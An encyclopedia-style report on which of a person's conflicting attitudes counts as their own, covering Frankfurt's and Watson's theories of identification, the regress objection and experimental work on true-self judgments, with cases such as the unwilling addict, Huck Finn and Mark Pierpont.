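# Which of two conflicting attitudes is really one's own: deep-self theories and true-self judgments

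## The question and the cases behind it

A person can want something and reject that want, or believe one thing and feel drawn to its opposite. Philosophers ask which of the two attitudes, if either, is really the person's own. The question comes up in the theory of free will, because someone who acts on a desire that is in some sense not his own seems less than fully free. It also comes up in disputes about moral responsibility and about authenticity, the ideal of being true to oneself. Since the mid-2000s, psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied how ordinary people answer it when they judge someone else.

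*Identification* is whatever makes a desire count as a person's own rather than as a force acting on him. An *external attitude* is one that occurs in a person's mind but does not count as his own. The dispute is over what identification consists in, which these definitions leave open.

### Four cases

Harry Frankfurt introduced the *unwilling addict* in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). The addict hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might free him from it, but the craving is always too strong for him to resist. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it. These are conflicting *first-order desires*, meaning desires to do or have something. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him.

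Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As Jim grows excited at being nearly free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has grown up among people who treat slaves as property, and he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner. He decides to paddle ashore and tell, and at once feels "easy and happy and light as a feather". Then he meets men hunting for runaways, and he lies to make them think the man on the raft is his father, sick with smallpox. Huck does not conclude that slavery is wrong. Much later, in the passage that opens *Huck vs. Jojo* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2014), he still thinks he is wicked and believes that Providence has been watching him.

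Moral philosophers have used Huck as an example for decades. Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compared his conscience with that of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, made him an example of *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment. In the inverse kind, that judgment is mistaken, and the person does the right thing by acting against it. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the whole novel, especially its final part, does not support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. Twain's character may therefore not fit the description, but a simplified Huck can still illustrate the problem.

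In an essay for the *New York Times*, Knobe (2011) described the real case of Mark Pierpont, who began by handing out tracts in gay bars and rose to prominence in the evangelical effort to "cure" gay people of their desires, at times addressing crowds in the thousands. Pierpont was gay himself and constantly worked to suppress his continuing desire for other men. In the documentary *Protagonist*, he described an almost physical revulsion at his own desires, which he welcomed because he believed God hated sin in the same way. Knobe imagined two onlookers. One thinks that Pierpont has always wanted, deep down, to be with a man, and that he got the idea from society that this was forbidden. The other thinks that Pierpont is fundamentally a Christian and would betray what is most essential to him if he gave in to his desires.

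The fourth man comes from an experiment. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) prints the vignette in full. He lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality, and he agrees that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally. But he sometimes feels a pull the other way, and sometimes he acts on it and ends up fostering discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling it. The vignette calls him Jim, but this report uses George, his name in an earlier version, to distinguish him from Twain's Jim.

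George's case can be reversed. Imagine a man, loosely modelled on Huck, who lives in a racist culture and shares its outlook, but sometimes feels and obeys a pull toward equality and wishes it would go away. In *Lovers of the Good*, Kauppinen (2006) listed both men's attitudes side by side as the earlier version gave them: a belief about what he ought to do, a desire against it, guilt, and a wish to be rid of the desire. The two lists differ only in what the attitudes are about. A theory that considers only how a person's attitudes are arranged, and not their content, therefore implies the same verdict on both men.

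| Case | What he sides with on reflection | What pulls against it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Refraining from the drug | Craving for the drug | Takes the drug every time |
| Huck | Reporting Jim | Wanting to protect Jim | Protects Jim |
| Pierpont | Living by his Christian convictions | Desire for other men | Struggles to suppress the desire |
| George | Treating all races equally | A pull toward discrimination | Sometimes gives in |

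### Why "both are his" does not settle it

Both attitudes are the man's in the sense that they are in his head and nobody else's, so one might object that there is nothing to ask. Frankfurt grants that whichever desire wins, the addict acts on a desire that is literally his own. But the addict also sides with one of the two and so makes it, in Frankfurt's phrase, "more truly his own". When the addict sides against his craving, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully describe it as a force other than himself, though Frankfurt admits that this description is puzzling. A theory of identification has to explain how the description could be true of something that goes on inside the addict.

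Social psychologists have long divided the causes of behaviour into those inside the person and those in the surrounding situation. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman observe in *The True Self* that this division is too coarse here. The addict's two desires are both inside the person, as are the two sides of a conservative gay Christian's conflict, yet people still tend to think that one is more authentic than the other. People make a similar distinction when they talk about values. Newman and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to treat her child fairly but also wants to scream when she gets upset. She has both desires, but it would be natural to say that she values treating the child fairly and wrong to say that she values screaming.

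Some people who insist that both attitudes are Pierpont's make the stronger claim that both define him. The writer Noah Millman, whose reply to Knobe appears in The Dish's *The True Self*, wagered that from Pierpont's own point of view the real Pierpont is "the one in conflict", since his desires do not come from the devil and his repression does not come from society. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, presents a similar view with the more ordinary example of a shy person who longs for company. On this view, she is both shy and sociable, so asking which she really is phrases the question badly.

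This is a serious position, but it is a conclusion about a particular person and has to be argued for case by case. It is far more plausible of Pierpont, who built a life around one side of his conflict, than of someone with a passing urge to shout. Even if it is true of Pierpont, he still has to choose. The Practical Ethics author accepts that a true self with both sides in it cannot by itself guide anyone. The practical question is then which parts of himself a person should be faithful to, and the author would answer it by asking which parts are valuable.

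### Four things "his own" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "really one's own" covers several questions, and writers do not always say which one they are answering.

It can concern identification: which attitude does he side with? The addict sides with refraining, even as he reaches for the drug.

The question can concern responsibility. When George gives in and favours one race over another, does the act show something about him, so that others may hold it against him, or did something merely happen in him? Philosophers call this kind of responsibility *attributability*, and an action is attributable to a person when it shows something about them.

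The phrase can also concern what makes him the person he is. The test is then whether people who know him would feel they had lost him if a given trait changed. Strohminger and colleagues describe research in which relatives of people with neurodegenerative disease judged that patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly disrupts moral capacities, had changed more "deep down" than patients with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. A trait could pass this test even if the person had never reflected on it, let alone endorsed it.

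Finally, the phrase can concern which of a person's conflicting attitudes other people should respect or serve. A friend, a doctor or a relative with power of attorney may have to decide this. So may a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people value from what they say, do or approve of.

In Huck's case, the answer depends on what makes an attitude his own. If siding with an attitude means endorsing it on reflection, Huck sides with his conscience, since he thinks he ought to report Jim and feels relief once he has decided to. Yet Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves praise for protecting Jim, so in the sense that matters for responsibility, his wish to help Jim seems to be his own. What makes Huck the boy he is seems harder to settle. Arpaly, whose reading Kauppinen follows, holds that Huck's wish to help is bound up with how he perceives Jim and with his other feelings and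 desires, and that it shows in acts such as apologising to Jim. On her reading, his belief about what he ought to do is abstract and cut off from most of the rest of him. But his upbringing gave him that belief, and it torments him for much of the book.

Suppose a friend could either strengthen Huck's resolve to report Jim or talk him out of it. The friend should talk him out of it, mainly because Jim's freedom is at stake. That reason would hold even if loyalty to slave-owners were Huck's most deeply rooted trait. So we can judge which of Huck's attitudes others should support without first deciding which one is really his own.

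In Pierpont's case, by contrast, the life most at stake is his own. The Practical Ethics author still does not let the question of who Pierpont really is decide what his friends should encourage, tempting as that is. On the author's account, one could hold that authenticity gives Pierpont some reason to fight his desires, but that other reasons, including his well-being, can defeat it.

### Reflection and impulse

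There are two old answers, and they are exact opposites. The first is that a person's real self is what he stands by on reflection. Newman and colleagues, who trace this answer from Aristotle to Frankfurt, explain that if someone reflects carefully and decides that one of his desires is deeply wrong, the decision, not the desire, reveals who he is. On this view, urges and whims come and go, but the capacity to step back and assess them sets human beings apart. The bioethicist David DeGrazia, quoted in the Practical Ethics post, says that "who we are has everything to do with what we value." *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls such views "reflectivist" and names Frankfurt and Watson among their proponents.

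The other answer is associated with novelists and poets, such as André Gide, whom Newman and colleagues cite. On this view, a person reveals his true self when he stops reflecting, and most of all when emotion so overwhelms him that he cannot control what he does. According to the Practical Ethics author, Knobe reported that in a case like Pierpont's the general public tends to prefer this answer, while most philosophers prefer the reflective one. One argument for it is that upbringing and social pressure influence reflection, so what a person thinks on reflection may be what others taught him to think. Experimental psychologists who study the subject use the term *surface self* for the parts of a person that he learned from society or from others.

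If reflection reveals the real self, the second column of the table above gives the person's own attitude in all four cases. If impulse does, the third column gives it. The reflection answer gives plausible results for the addict and George, but it implies that the real Huck wants to send his friend back into slavery. The impulse answer avoids that result, but it implies that the real George discriminates and the real addict simply wants his drug. The argument from social pressure does not solve this problem. Huck learned his belief in slavery from the people around him, but George's belief in equality is also common in his culture, and few would call it a veneer for that reason. In experiments, people do not consistently choose either answer, and their own moral views seem to affect which one they choose.

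### Deep self, true self and the positions in dispute

The literature uses the terms "real self", "authentic self", "essential self", "deep self" and "true self", and Strohminger and colleagues treat several of them as labels for one idea. This report distinguishes the last two. The *deep self* is a theoretical notion, the part of a person's psychology whose attitudes count as really his own according to a philosophical account, such as those that Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, classes as deep self views. The *true self* is an everyday concept that people use when they talk about who someone "really is, deep down", and experimenters study it by asking them. A philosopher's account of the deep self could be correct even if most people's judgments about true selves conflict with it. People could also agree closely about someone's true self without there being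 any such thing. Most psychologists describe the belief in a true self, but some, including Carl Rogers, have held that the true self exists.

Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own when he has a *second-order volition* for it, meaning that he wants that desire to be the one that moves him to act. Watson looks instead to the person's *valuational system*, the considerations and judgments by which he ranks what is worth doing, and contrasts it with his *motivational system*, the considerations that actually move him. On the caring view, a person's cares determine which attitudes are his own, where a *care* is a lasting attachment that shapes motives, emotions, judgments and commitments together. Arpaly and Schroeder do not single out any part of the mind in this way. On their whole-self view, praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated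 with the rest of the personality.

Newman and colleagues, who study the everyday concept of a true self, argue for a *good-true-self effect*, a tendency to place in another person's true self whatever the observer finds morally good. Kauppinen accepts that observers' values influence what they attribute to others, but explains this as charity, the ordinary practice of interpreting people as coherent and decent where the evidence allows. The Practical Ethics author is more critical, concluding that if people do judge this way, their judgments reflect their own values more than the person they are judging, and the common notion of a true self is inadequate.

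## Frankfurt's view: the desire one wants to act on

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt tried to say what a person is. P. F. Strawson, whose usage was standard at the time, applied the word to anything that has both states of mind and a body, which would make many animals persons. Frankfurt instead argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. His account of which desires are a person's own develops from that argument.

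### From desires to volitions

Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. Someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, and while strongly preferring something else. We can therefore learn little about what a man will do from a list of his first-order desires. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person, or would move him, all the way to action. This can differ from what he intends. A man may firmly intend to work all evening and then watch television, in which case his will was the desire to watch television.

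People also have *second-order desires*, which are desires to have certain desires. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to desire the drug, but he does not want that desire to change what he does. He has no wish to take the drug, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he cannot.

A man may instead want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. This is a second-order volition because he wants the desire to determine what he does, not merely to have it. Unlike the physician's wish, it presupposes that he already has the first-order desire. Whether he gets what he wants depends on which desire moves him when the time comes.

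Frankfurt reserves the word "person" for beings with second-order volitions. A *wanton* has first-order desires, and perhaps some second-order ones, but does not care which desire becomes his will. Non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may deliberate cleverly about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether he wants those desires to move him to act.

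People need not form second-order volitions deliberately. Some people are kind by nature and want to be, without ever thinking about it. The volitions also don't have to be moral. Frankfurt allows that a person may form them capriciously, and he puts no restriction on the grounds for them.

Frankfurt's theory therefore does not automatically identify Huck with his conscience. Huck believes that he ought to report Jim, but that belief is not a preference about which desire moves him to act. If he wanted to act on his wish to protect Jim, that wish would be his own on Frankfurt's account, however wicked he thought it. George's case is simpler. He wishes that the pull toward discrimination would go away, so it is external to him.

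### Three addicts

Frankfurt applies the theory to three men with the same physiological addiction, which none of them can resist.

The unwilling addict has a second-order volition to act on his desire to refrain, so that desire is his own and the craving is external. But the craving moves him to act, so he does not have the will he wants, and his will is not free.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, perhaps because of conditioning, but he has no preference about which one wins. Frankfurt declines to call him neutral, since that would suggest that he found the desires equally acceptable. Neither desire is more truly his, because nothing in him apart from those desires could favor one over the other. Although nothing frustrates his will, he also lacks freedom of the will, in Frankfurt's words, "by default".

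The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. On Frankfurt's view, the craving is his own, but his will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. He still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because his wanting the craving to move him also helps make it do so. Frankfurt concludes that the addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

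Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traces this split to two ideas of freedom in the 1971 paper. On the first, a person's will is free only if he could have had a different will. On the second, it is enough that he has the will he wants, even if he could have had no other. The willing addict is free only in the second, weaker sense. Frankfurt reserved the term "freedom of the will" for the stronger idea, but Rostbøll argues that his later papers drop it and keep the weaker one. The theory then depends entirely on harmony between what someone wants and what he wants to want, which can come about in ways that have little to do with anything the person did.

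Another objection concerns Frankfurt's verdict on the unwilling addict. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) argues that an alcoholic can sincerely want her desire to get drunk not to move her to act, even though that desire is a central part of who she is. People disapprove of some of their own features, yet those features still shape much of what they do. On this objection, Frankfurt confuses the desires that are our own with the desires that should be our own if we are to be free.

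Frankfurt gives his fullest account of external desires in his 2004 Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005), where he compares such desires to seizures and muscle spasms. He imagines a loving father who suddenly feels an urge to kill his son. The urge is real, and it may reveal something about the father's unconscious, but he does not really want his son dead. Frankfurt thinks the father does not have even a weak, outweighed reason to kill him, because a desire gives someone a reason only once he has accepted it.

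That is persuasive about the father, whose urge comes from nowhere and connects with nothing else in his life. But the alcoholic's desire may determine where she goes in the evening, whom she sees and what she lies about. A desire that shapes so much of her life is not much like a spasm, and if it is external to her, that must be due to more than her wish to be without it.

### The regress objection

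Suppose the unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win because his father despised addicts, and he wishes he could stop caring what his father thought. He now has a craving, a second-order volition against the craving, and a third-order desire against that volition. If the highest desire is always the one that is really his own, the answer may change whenever he reflects again. But if the highest desire is sometimes not his own, being higher cannot be what gives the second-order volition its authority.

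Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, used Frankfurt's own term to ask whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions. These volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases the number of competing desires, and nothing so far gives any of those desires special status. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as a wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins, and the same could happen at every higher level.

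The word "higher" makes it easy to overlook an assumption in Frankfurt's view. Peeters (2016) points out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that a second-order desire is higher in the sense that it is about another desire, but that Frankfurt also treats it as having more authority, which does not follow. Peeters quotes Stoecker's description of this assumption as "glaring favouritism with respect to the higher parts of the soul".

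In *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action*, Thalberg (1978) asked what distinguishes harmless desires from those produced by childhood conditioning, hypnosis, addiction or neurosis. Acting on a desire usually makes an action freer, but acting on one of the latter seems not to. A hierarchy of desires cannot be the whole answer, because each of these causes could also produce a second-order volition. For example, a strict upbringing may leave a woman ashamed of an innocent desire and anxious that it should never move her to act. Her anxiety is not any more her own just because it is about another desire.

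Frankfurt recognized the danger of an infinite regress in 1971. He wrote that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" stops a person from refusing to side with any desire until he has formed a higher-order one. But he thought the series could end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man unreservedly wants to be a hard worker and is asked whether he also wants to want that, he can properly reply that the question does not arise.

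Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission of defeat. If "decisive" only means that the man refuses to consider higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, the desire gets its authority from that and not from the hierarchy. Watson added that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. They ask what is worth doing, and their answer leads them to prefer that one desire win over another. His own theory builds on this idea.

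Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, describes the problem as a choice among three unattractive options. Either the series of endorsements goes on forever, or it stops arbitrarily, or the hierarchy is incomplete and something else has to supply the authority. Chen reads Frankfurt as accepting the third option. Frankfurt's later essays propose different candidates for the missing element.

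### Decisive commitment

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and conceded that a desire gains no authority merely by being higher-order. He now held that it gains authority only through a decision the person makes without reservation.

Frankfurt explained this with arithmetic. Someone who has worked out a sum and checked it could keep checking indefinitely. But once he believes that further accurate checks would only confirm his answer, he can accept it without reservation, and stopping there is not arbitrary. In the same way, Frankfurt argued, a person who finds no remaining conflict or doubt can decide in favour of a desire, and his decision makes it fully his own. The desire he rejects may persist, but it now conflicts with the man himself rather than with another of his desires.

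The analogy explains why someone who stops reflecting need not be lazy or stubborn. Its weakness is that a sum has a right answer regardless of anyone's confidence, and repeated checking gives evidence of that answer. It is hard to say what further reflection on a second-order volition would check. It might check whether the desire is worth acting on, but then the authority lies in the person's judgment of worth, much as Watson said. If there is nothing to get right, the person's confidence that more reflection would change nothing is only a prediction that he will stay as he is.

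Frankfurt cannot easily say that there is something to get right in siding with a desire, since he places no restriction on a person's grounds for doing so. Chen imagines an agent who reflects, endorses a desire, has no doubts, and when asked why, answers that he just feels like it. Chen likens this decision to the roll of a die, even though it meets Frankfurt's condition.

We also have to ask which of a person's decisions are his own, the same question that decisions were supposed to settle about desires. Rostbøll, who credits the point to Michael Bratman, observes that a person can decide something unwittingly and not identify with the decision, or decide and remain dissatisfied with having done so.

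Another objection draws on Freud's case of the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt regarded the Rat Man's divided will as an illness. According to Peeters, Velleman argued in *Identification and Identity* that the Rat Man fell ill because he tried to disown his hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends as a cure. Frankfurt replied in 2002 that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, while someone can reject a desire and remain fully aware of it.

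The distinction is fair, but Frankfurt blurred it himself in the Stanford lectures. He says that we push unacceptable desires away by a kind of "psychic immune response", possibly without being aware of it, and that this involves "barriers of repression and inhibition". An unconscious rejection is very different from the decision of someone who has checked his sum. If rejection can be unconscious, a person also may not know which of his desires he has rejected.

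### Satisfaction

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt gave up the appeal to decisions. On his new account, a person identifies with a desire when he has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of his whole mind, "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", and doesn't require him to feel content or to judge that things are good as they are. Frankfurt calls a person who is satisfied in this way *wholehearted*. If a person's higher-order volitions conflict, he is *ambivalent*, and Frankfurt holds that there is then no truth about which side he is on.

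Defining satisfaction as the absence of any inclination to change stops the infinite series. One can ask whether a person stands behind each of his volitions, commitments and decisions, because each is a further item in his mind. Satisfaction is an absence, so there is nothing further to endorse or disown. A man might wish he were less satisfied, but then he would have an inclination to change and so, by definition, would not be satisfied.

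Satisfaction less clearly answers Watson's question about authority. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's satisfied person is very close to Frankfurt's wanton, who also has no interest in changing his will. Frankfurt could reply that the satisfied person has second-order volitions, which the wanton lacks. But Watson had asked whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, and a person who has such volitions but no inclination to do anything about them seems to fit that description.

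Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but cannot be sufficient, because we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. Adding this requirement would change Frankfurt's theory from a "structural" view to a "procedural" one. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) draws this distinction between structural hierarchical views, including Frankfurt's and Bratman's, and the procedural views of philosophers such as Dworkin, Christman and Mele. It treats the two as different responses to the regress.

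Resignation shows why the origin of satisfaction might matter. Suppose an unwilling addict struggles against his craving for twenty years, fails every time, and then stops struggling. He has not come to like the drug or changed his mind about the harm it has done him, but he is tired and no longer has any inclination to resist. It would be odd if the craving had become his own because he wore out. Depression can produce the same lack of resistance, as can habit in someone who has never considered that his life might be different.

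The best answer is a requirement that Frankfurt himself attached to satisfaction in 1992. The absence of any urge to change has to be reflective, meaning that it results from the person's understanding and evaluation of his own condition, even though he does not deliberately bring it about. This deals with depression fairly well. A depressed man may have stopped minding which desires move him because he cannot mind about anything, not because of any view he takes of those desires. We can ask whether he would want to change if his energy returned tomorrow and his opinion of his life stayed the same. If he would, his lack of any urge to change was a symptom of his depression and is little evidence of which desires are his own.

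Habit is less of a problem for Frankfurt's view than it may seem. In the Stanford lectures, he says that people identify with the contents of their own minds by default, usually so easily that they don't notice. He adds that higher-order responses need not be especially thoughtful. Most of the attitudes that are a person's own became so without explicit review, so a theory that required such review for every attitude would count very few as the person's own.

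Resignation is a harder case. Frankfurt says that we may consent to our attitudes "in weary resignation" as well as with approval, and that in both cases we take responsibility for them as expressions of ourselves. This is partly right. A man may be sadly resigned to his timidity, but it is still his, since calling an attitude someone's own does not imply praise for it.

But the exhausted addict still thinks that the drug has ruined him. If his resignation makes the craving his own, his considered judgment against it makes no difference. If the craving remains external because he still judges it bad, then its status depends on his evaluation rather than his satisfaction. Either way, Frankfurt's reflective condition leaves the theory relying heavily on evaluation, which was supposed to be the focus of Watson's theory.

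### Caring and volitional necessity

Frankfurt had meanwhile been developing his ideas about caring. Velleman notes that Frankfurt named his first collection of papers after "The Importance of What We Care About", which set the theme for his later work, rather than after one of the papers that founded his research programme. *The Reasons of Love* (2004) combines these lines of work, and Moran's review describes it as "a late grand synthesis". According to Quinn's review, the book grew out of lectures Frankfurt gave in 2000 and 2001.

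For Frankfurt, caring about something takes more than wanting it, however strongly. Someone who cares is also committed to the desire, so he wants to keep it and would try to sustain it if it weakened. By this standard, the willing addict cares about his drug. Some cares limit what a person can will. In his 1990s essay *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Frankfurt discusses actions that are wholly voluntary but to which we have no real alternative, although nobody coerces us and nothing physical compels us. A mother who cannot bring herself to abandon her child is under what he calls *volitional necessity*.

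Love is the chief source of such necessities. Nimtz (2000) lists the features of love in Frankfurt's account, including that the lover accepts the beloved's interests as his own and that love leads directly to action. A lover needs no additional volition to help the person he loves, whereas someone who thinks it his duty to help people in danger needs a further desire to do his duty before he acts.

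This account of love gives Frankfurt a new way to stop the regress. If love moves someone without a further volition, there is no further volition to authenticate. And if they cannot will anything else, they have no practical need to ask whether to side with what they love. In the Stanford lectures, Frankfurt even argues that practical reason gets its authority from love.

But the unwilling addict cannot do otherwise either. For Frankfurt, the difference is that the addict badly wants to be rid of his inability, while the mother does not want to be rid of hers. Endorsement then separates a necessity that expresses a person from one that overpowers him, and Watson can ask the same question about this endorsement that he asked about second-order volitions.

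A care has the clear advantage of being lasting and wide-reaching, so it is more than another competing desire. That may well be a reason to count it as the person's own. But this reason depends on how much of the person's life the care organises, and it would hold even if the person had no desires about their desires. Sripada and others build the caring view on this basis, without Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires.

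Frankfurt may also be answering a different question in the later essays. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that the early ones focus mainly on when a desire belongs to someone in the way that moral appraisal requires, while the later ones are more concerned with an ideal of psychic health. Such an ideal can be a good one and still be a bad test of whether a desire is someone's own, because a person can be painfully divided, and worse off for it, even though both sides of the division are his.

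### Ownership without unity

Chen proposes separating the two things that wholeheartedness combined. In *weak identification*, a person takes an active part in having a desire and endorses it as his own, but may still be conflicted. In *strong identification*, he endorses it wholeheartedly. Chen argues that weak identification is enough for ownership and for the freedom that responsibility requires, and that stronger identification makes a person freer and more responsible by degrees.

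In one of Chen's examples, a dieter named Jones thinks it better not to drink cola but wants the sugar. He usually resists. He can still be wholehearted, since a desire can persist after he has rejected it. But suppose he also partly wants that desire to prevail. Frankfurt would then have to call him ambivalent and say that there is no truth about which side he is on. It seems more accurate to say that abstaining is his own aim and that he pursues it with mixed feelings, which Chen's distinction allows.

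Chen's version is again open to Watson's objection. Weak identification is essentially the second-order volition of 1971, and wholeheartedness was Frankfurt's attempt to explain why such a volition has authority. If Chen is right that wholeheartedness fails to explain this, removing the requirement makes the theory less demanding but leaves that authority unexplained. Chen's version also allows a person to identify with both sides of a conflict. Pierpont's faith and his desire for men could then both be his own, perhaps to different degrees, and the theory would not determine which he should follow.

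Some critics think unity is the wrong ideal. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that treating a harmonious self as healthy and a consistent will as ethically best has substantial drawbacks. In a recent essay, Whiting questions the place of identification in love. On Whiting's reading, Aristotle and Iris Murdoch both offer coherent accounts of love that do not require the lover to identify with the beloved, and both treat a mother's love for her children as a model of concern for another person as separate from oneself. If they are right, a person can love without taking the beloved's interests as his own, and love is less suited to explaining what identification is.

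Whiting ends by comparing Sethe, who kills her daughter in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, with Frankfurt's example of Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. In Frankfurt's account, Agamemnon loves both his daughter and the army he commands. He cannot willingly betray either, and neither love is external to him, so volitional necessity gives no reason to call one more truly his own than the other.

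## Watson's view: what one judges worth doing

In *Free Agency*, Watson defends the old idea that a person is free to the extent that he can do or get what he wants. He grants that this idea seems too simple to account for addictions, manias and phobias. A kleptomaniac steals intentionally, so he is evidently able to steal, and the idea seems to imply that he is free. Watson replies that "what he most wants" can mean either what he desires most strongly or what he values most. When the kleptomaniac steals, he gets what he desires most strongly, but his own will keeps him from getting what he values most.

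### Wanting without valuing

Watson takes the distinction from Plato and explains it by contrast with Hume. Suppose a person rates how good each possible outcome would be, weights those ratings by how likely each action is to bring the outcomes about, and chooses the action with the highest total. On Hume's picture, the person uses reason to estimate the probabilities and do the sums, but the ratings come from desires. On Plato's picture, the person also uses reason to set the ratings, and judging a thing good already involves wanting it. Appetites and emotions such as hunger, anger and fear are a separate source of motivation, and they move people whether or not they judge the action worth doing.

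What a person desires can therefore differ from what they value. Often they see some value in what they desire, but the desire is out of proportion to it. A driver at a party may see some value in another drink and more in getting home safely, yet want the drink more. Watson's more striking examples are of people who see no value in what they desire. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson holds that neither of them gives the act any positive value, so there is none for other considerations to outweigh.

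This matters because an outweighed consideration still counts for something. If the mother placed even a small value on drowning the child, she would have to think that she gave up a small good when she lifted him out of the water, and she does not think that. Her case resembles Frankfurt's example of a father with an urge to kill his son. Frankfurt stresses that the father has not accepted his urge, while Watson's point is that the mother sees nothing good in drowning her child.

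Both of Watson's examples are passing impulses, but he thinks a person can be estranged in the same way from a desire that lasts for years. He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. The first is a celibate who thinks there is something to be said for sex but more for abstinence, so he regards abstaining as a loss, even if a small one. The second thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He does not count them as any reason to have sex, and he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Pierpont, in his years as a preacher, sounds much more like the second man than the first.

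Watson is less sure about this case than about the mother. The man would probably have to admit that sex would be pleasant, which seems to count in its favour. But Watson suggests that an anxious man might not enjoy it, and that whether pleasure is good may depend on what one takes pleasure in. An unsatisfied desire can also make a person suffer, but that only gives him a reason to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or cold showers might do that as well as sex. Someone who values sex would not think a cold shower was just as good.

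Watson is not hostile to appetite. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules fed them and kept hunger away for good. For Watson, whether a desire belongs with a person's values depends on why the person has it, not on its object. Someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because he enjoys eating or because he thinks he needs the nourishment.

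### The two systems

A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with his factual beliefs and probability estimates, lead him to judge that some action is "the thing for me to do in these circumstances, all things considered". His motivational system consists of the considerations that move him to act.

The two systems must overlap substantially. If a man said he valued helping the poor but never felt any inclination to help anyone, even when it required no sacrifice, we would conclude that he did not value it. But the systems need not coincide, and this makes unfree action possible. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal, for example, moves him independently of his judgments about what is worth doing. Watson thinks determinism is irrelevant to this lack of freedom, since desires to steal that arose at random would be just as compulsive. Human beings are free in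 some respects and to some degree. Only God, as traditionally conceived, would be free without qualification, because his judgment would be his only source of motivation.

A mismatch between the systems is not enough to make an action unfree, however. A man who stays for one more drink against his better judgment is weak-willed, but he could have gone home, whereas the kleptomaniac supposedly could not have left the shop empty-handed. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness from compulsion, and says in the main text that he still needs to show that unfree agents are unable to get what they want. This is a serious gap in a theory of freedom, but it matters less to the question of which desires are a person's own, because the drinker and the kleptomaniac both act against what they judge best.

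Watson and Frankfurt agree about the unwilling addict and George, both of whom judge that they should not act on the desire they want to be rid of. But the two philosophers can disagree about the willing addict. Frankfurt counts the craving as the addict's own because the addict wants to be moved by it. On Watson's view, it also matters whether the addict thinks taking the drug is worth doing. If he is delighted with his habit but would say in a sober moment that it is a worthless way to live, the craving does not reflect his values, however much he welcomes it.

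### Does a judgment of worth need backing?

Watson thinks that evaluations escape his objection to second-order volitions, partly because people usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which desire should prevail. Someone may come to value something he had never desired. Whatever makes an action seem worth doing to him also gives him reason to want the desire for it to prevail, so the second-order volition results from the evaluation and does not give the evaluation its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, the attitude that matters on Watson's account is only by implication an attitude towards one's own motives.

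Watson also argues that a person cannot disown his values in the way he can disown a desire. He calls the valuational system a person's standpoint, "the point of view from which one judges the world". A person can reject some of his principles, but only from the standpoint of other principles he still accepts. If he rejected them all at once, he would have no standpoint left and, Watson thinks, would lose his identity as an agent.

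This argument alone shows only that a person must keep some values, not that any particular value has authority over his desires. Frankfurt could say something similar about second-order volitions, since a person who rejects one of them may do so because of another.

Watson's better point is that rejecting a value, unlike rejecting a desire, means no longer holding it. An addict who rejects his craving still has it, but a man who rejects the principle that divorce is always wrong no longer holds that principle, unless he is deceiving himself. He may still feel an aversion to divorce, but he no longer judges it wrong. Because a person cannot sincerely make a judgment without endorsing it, he needs no further attitude to make the judgment his own.

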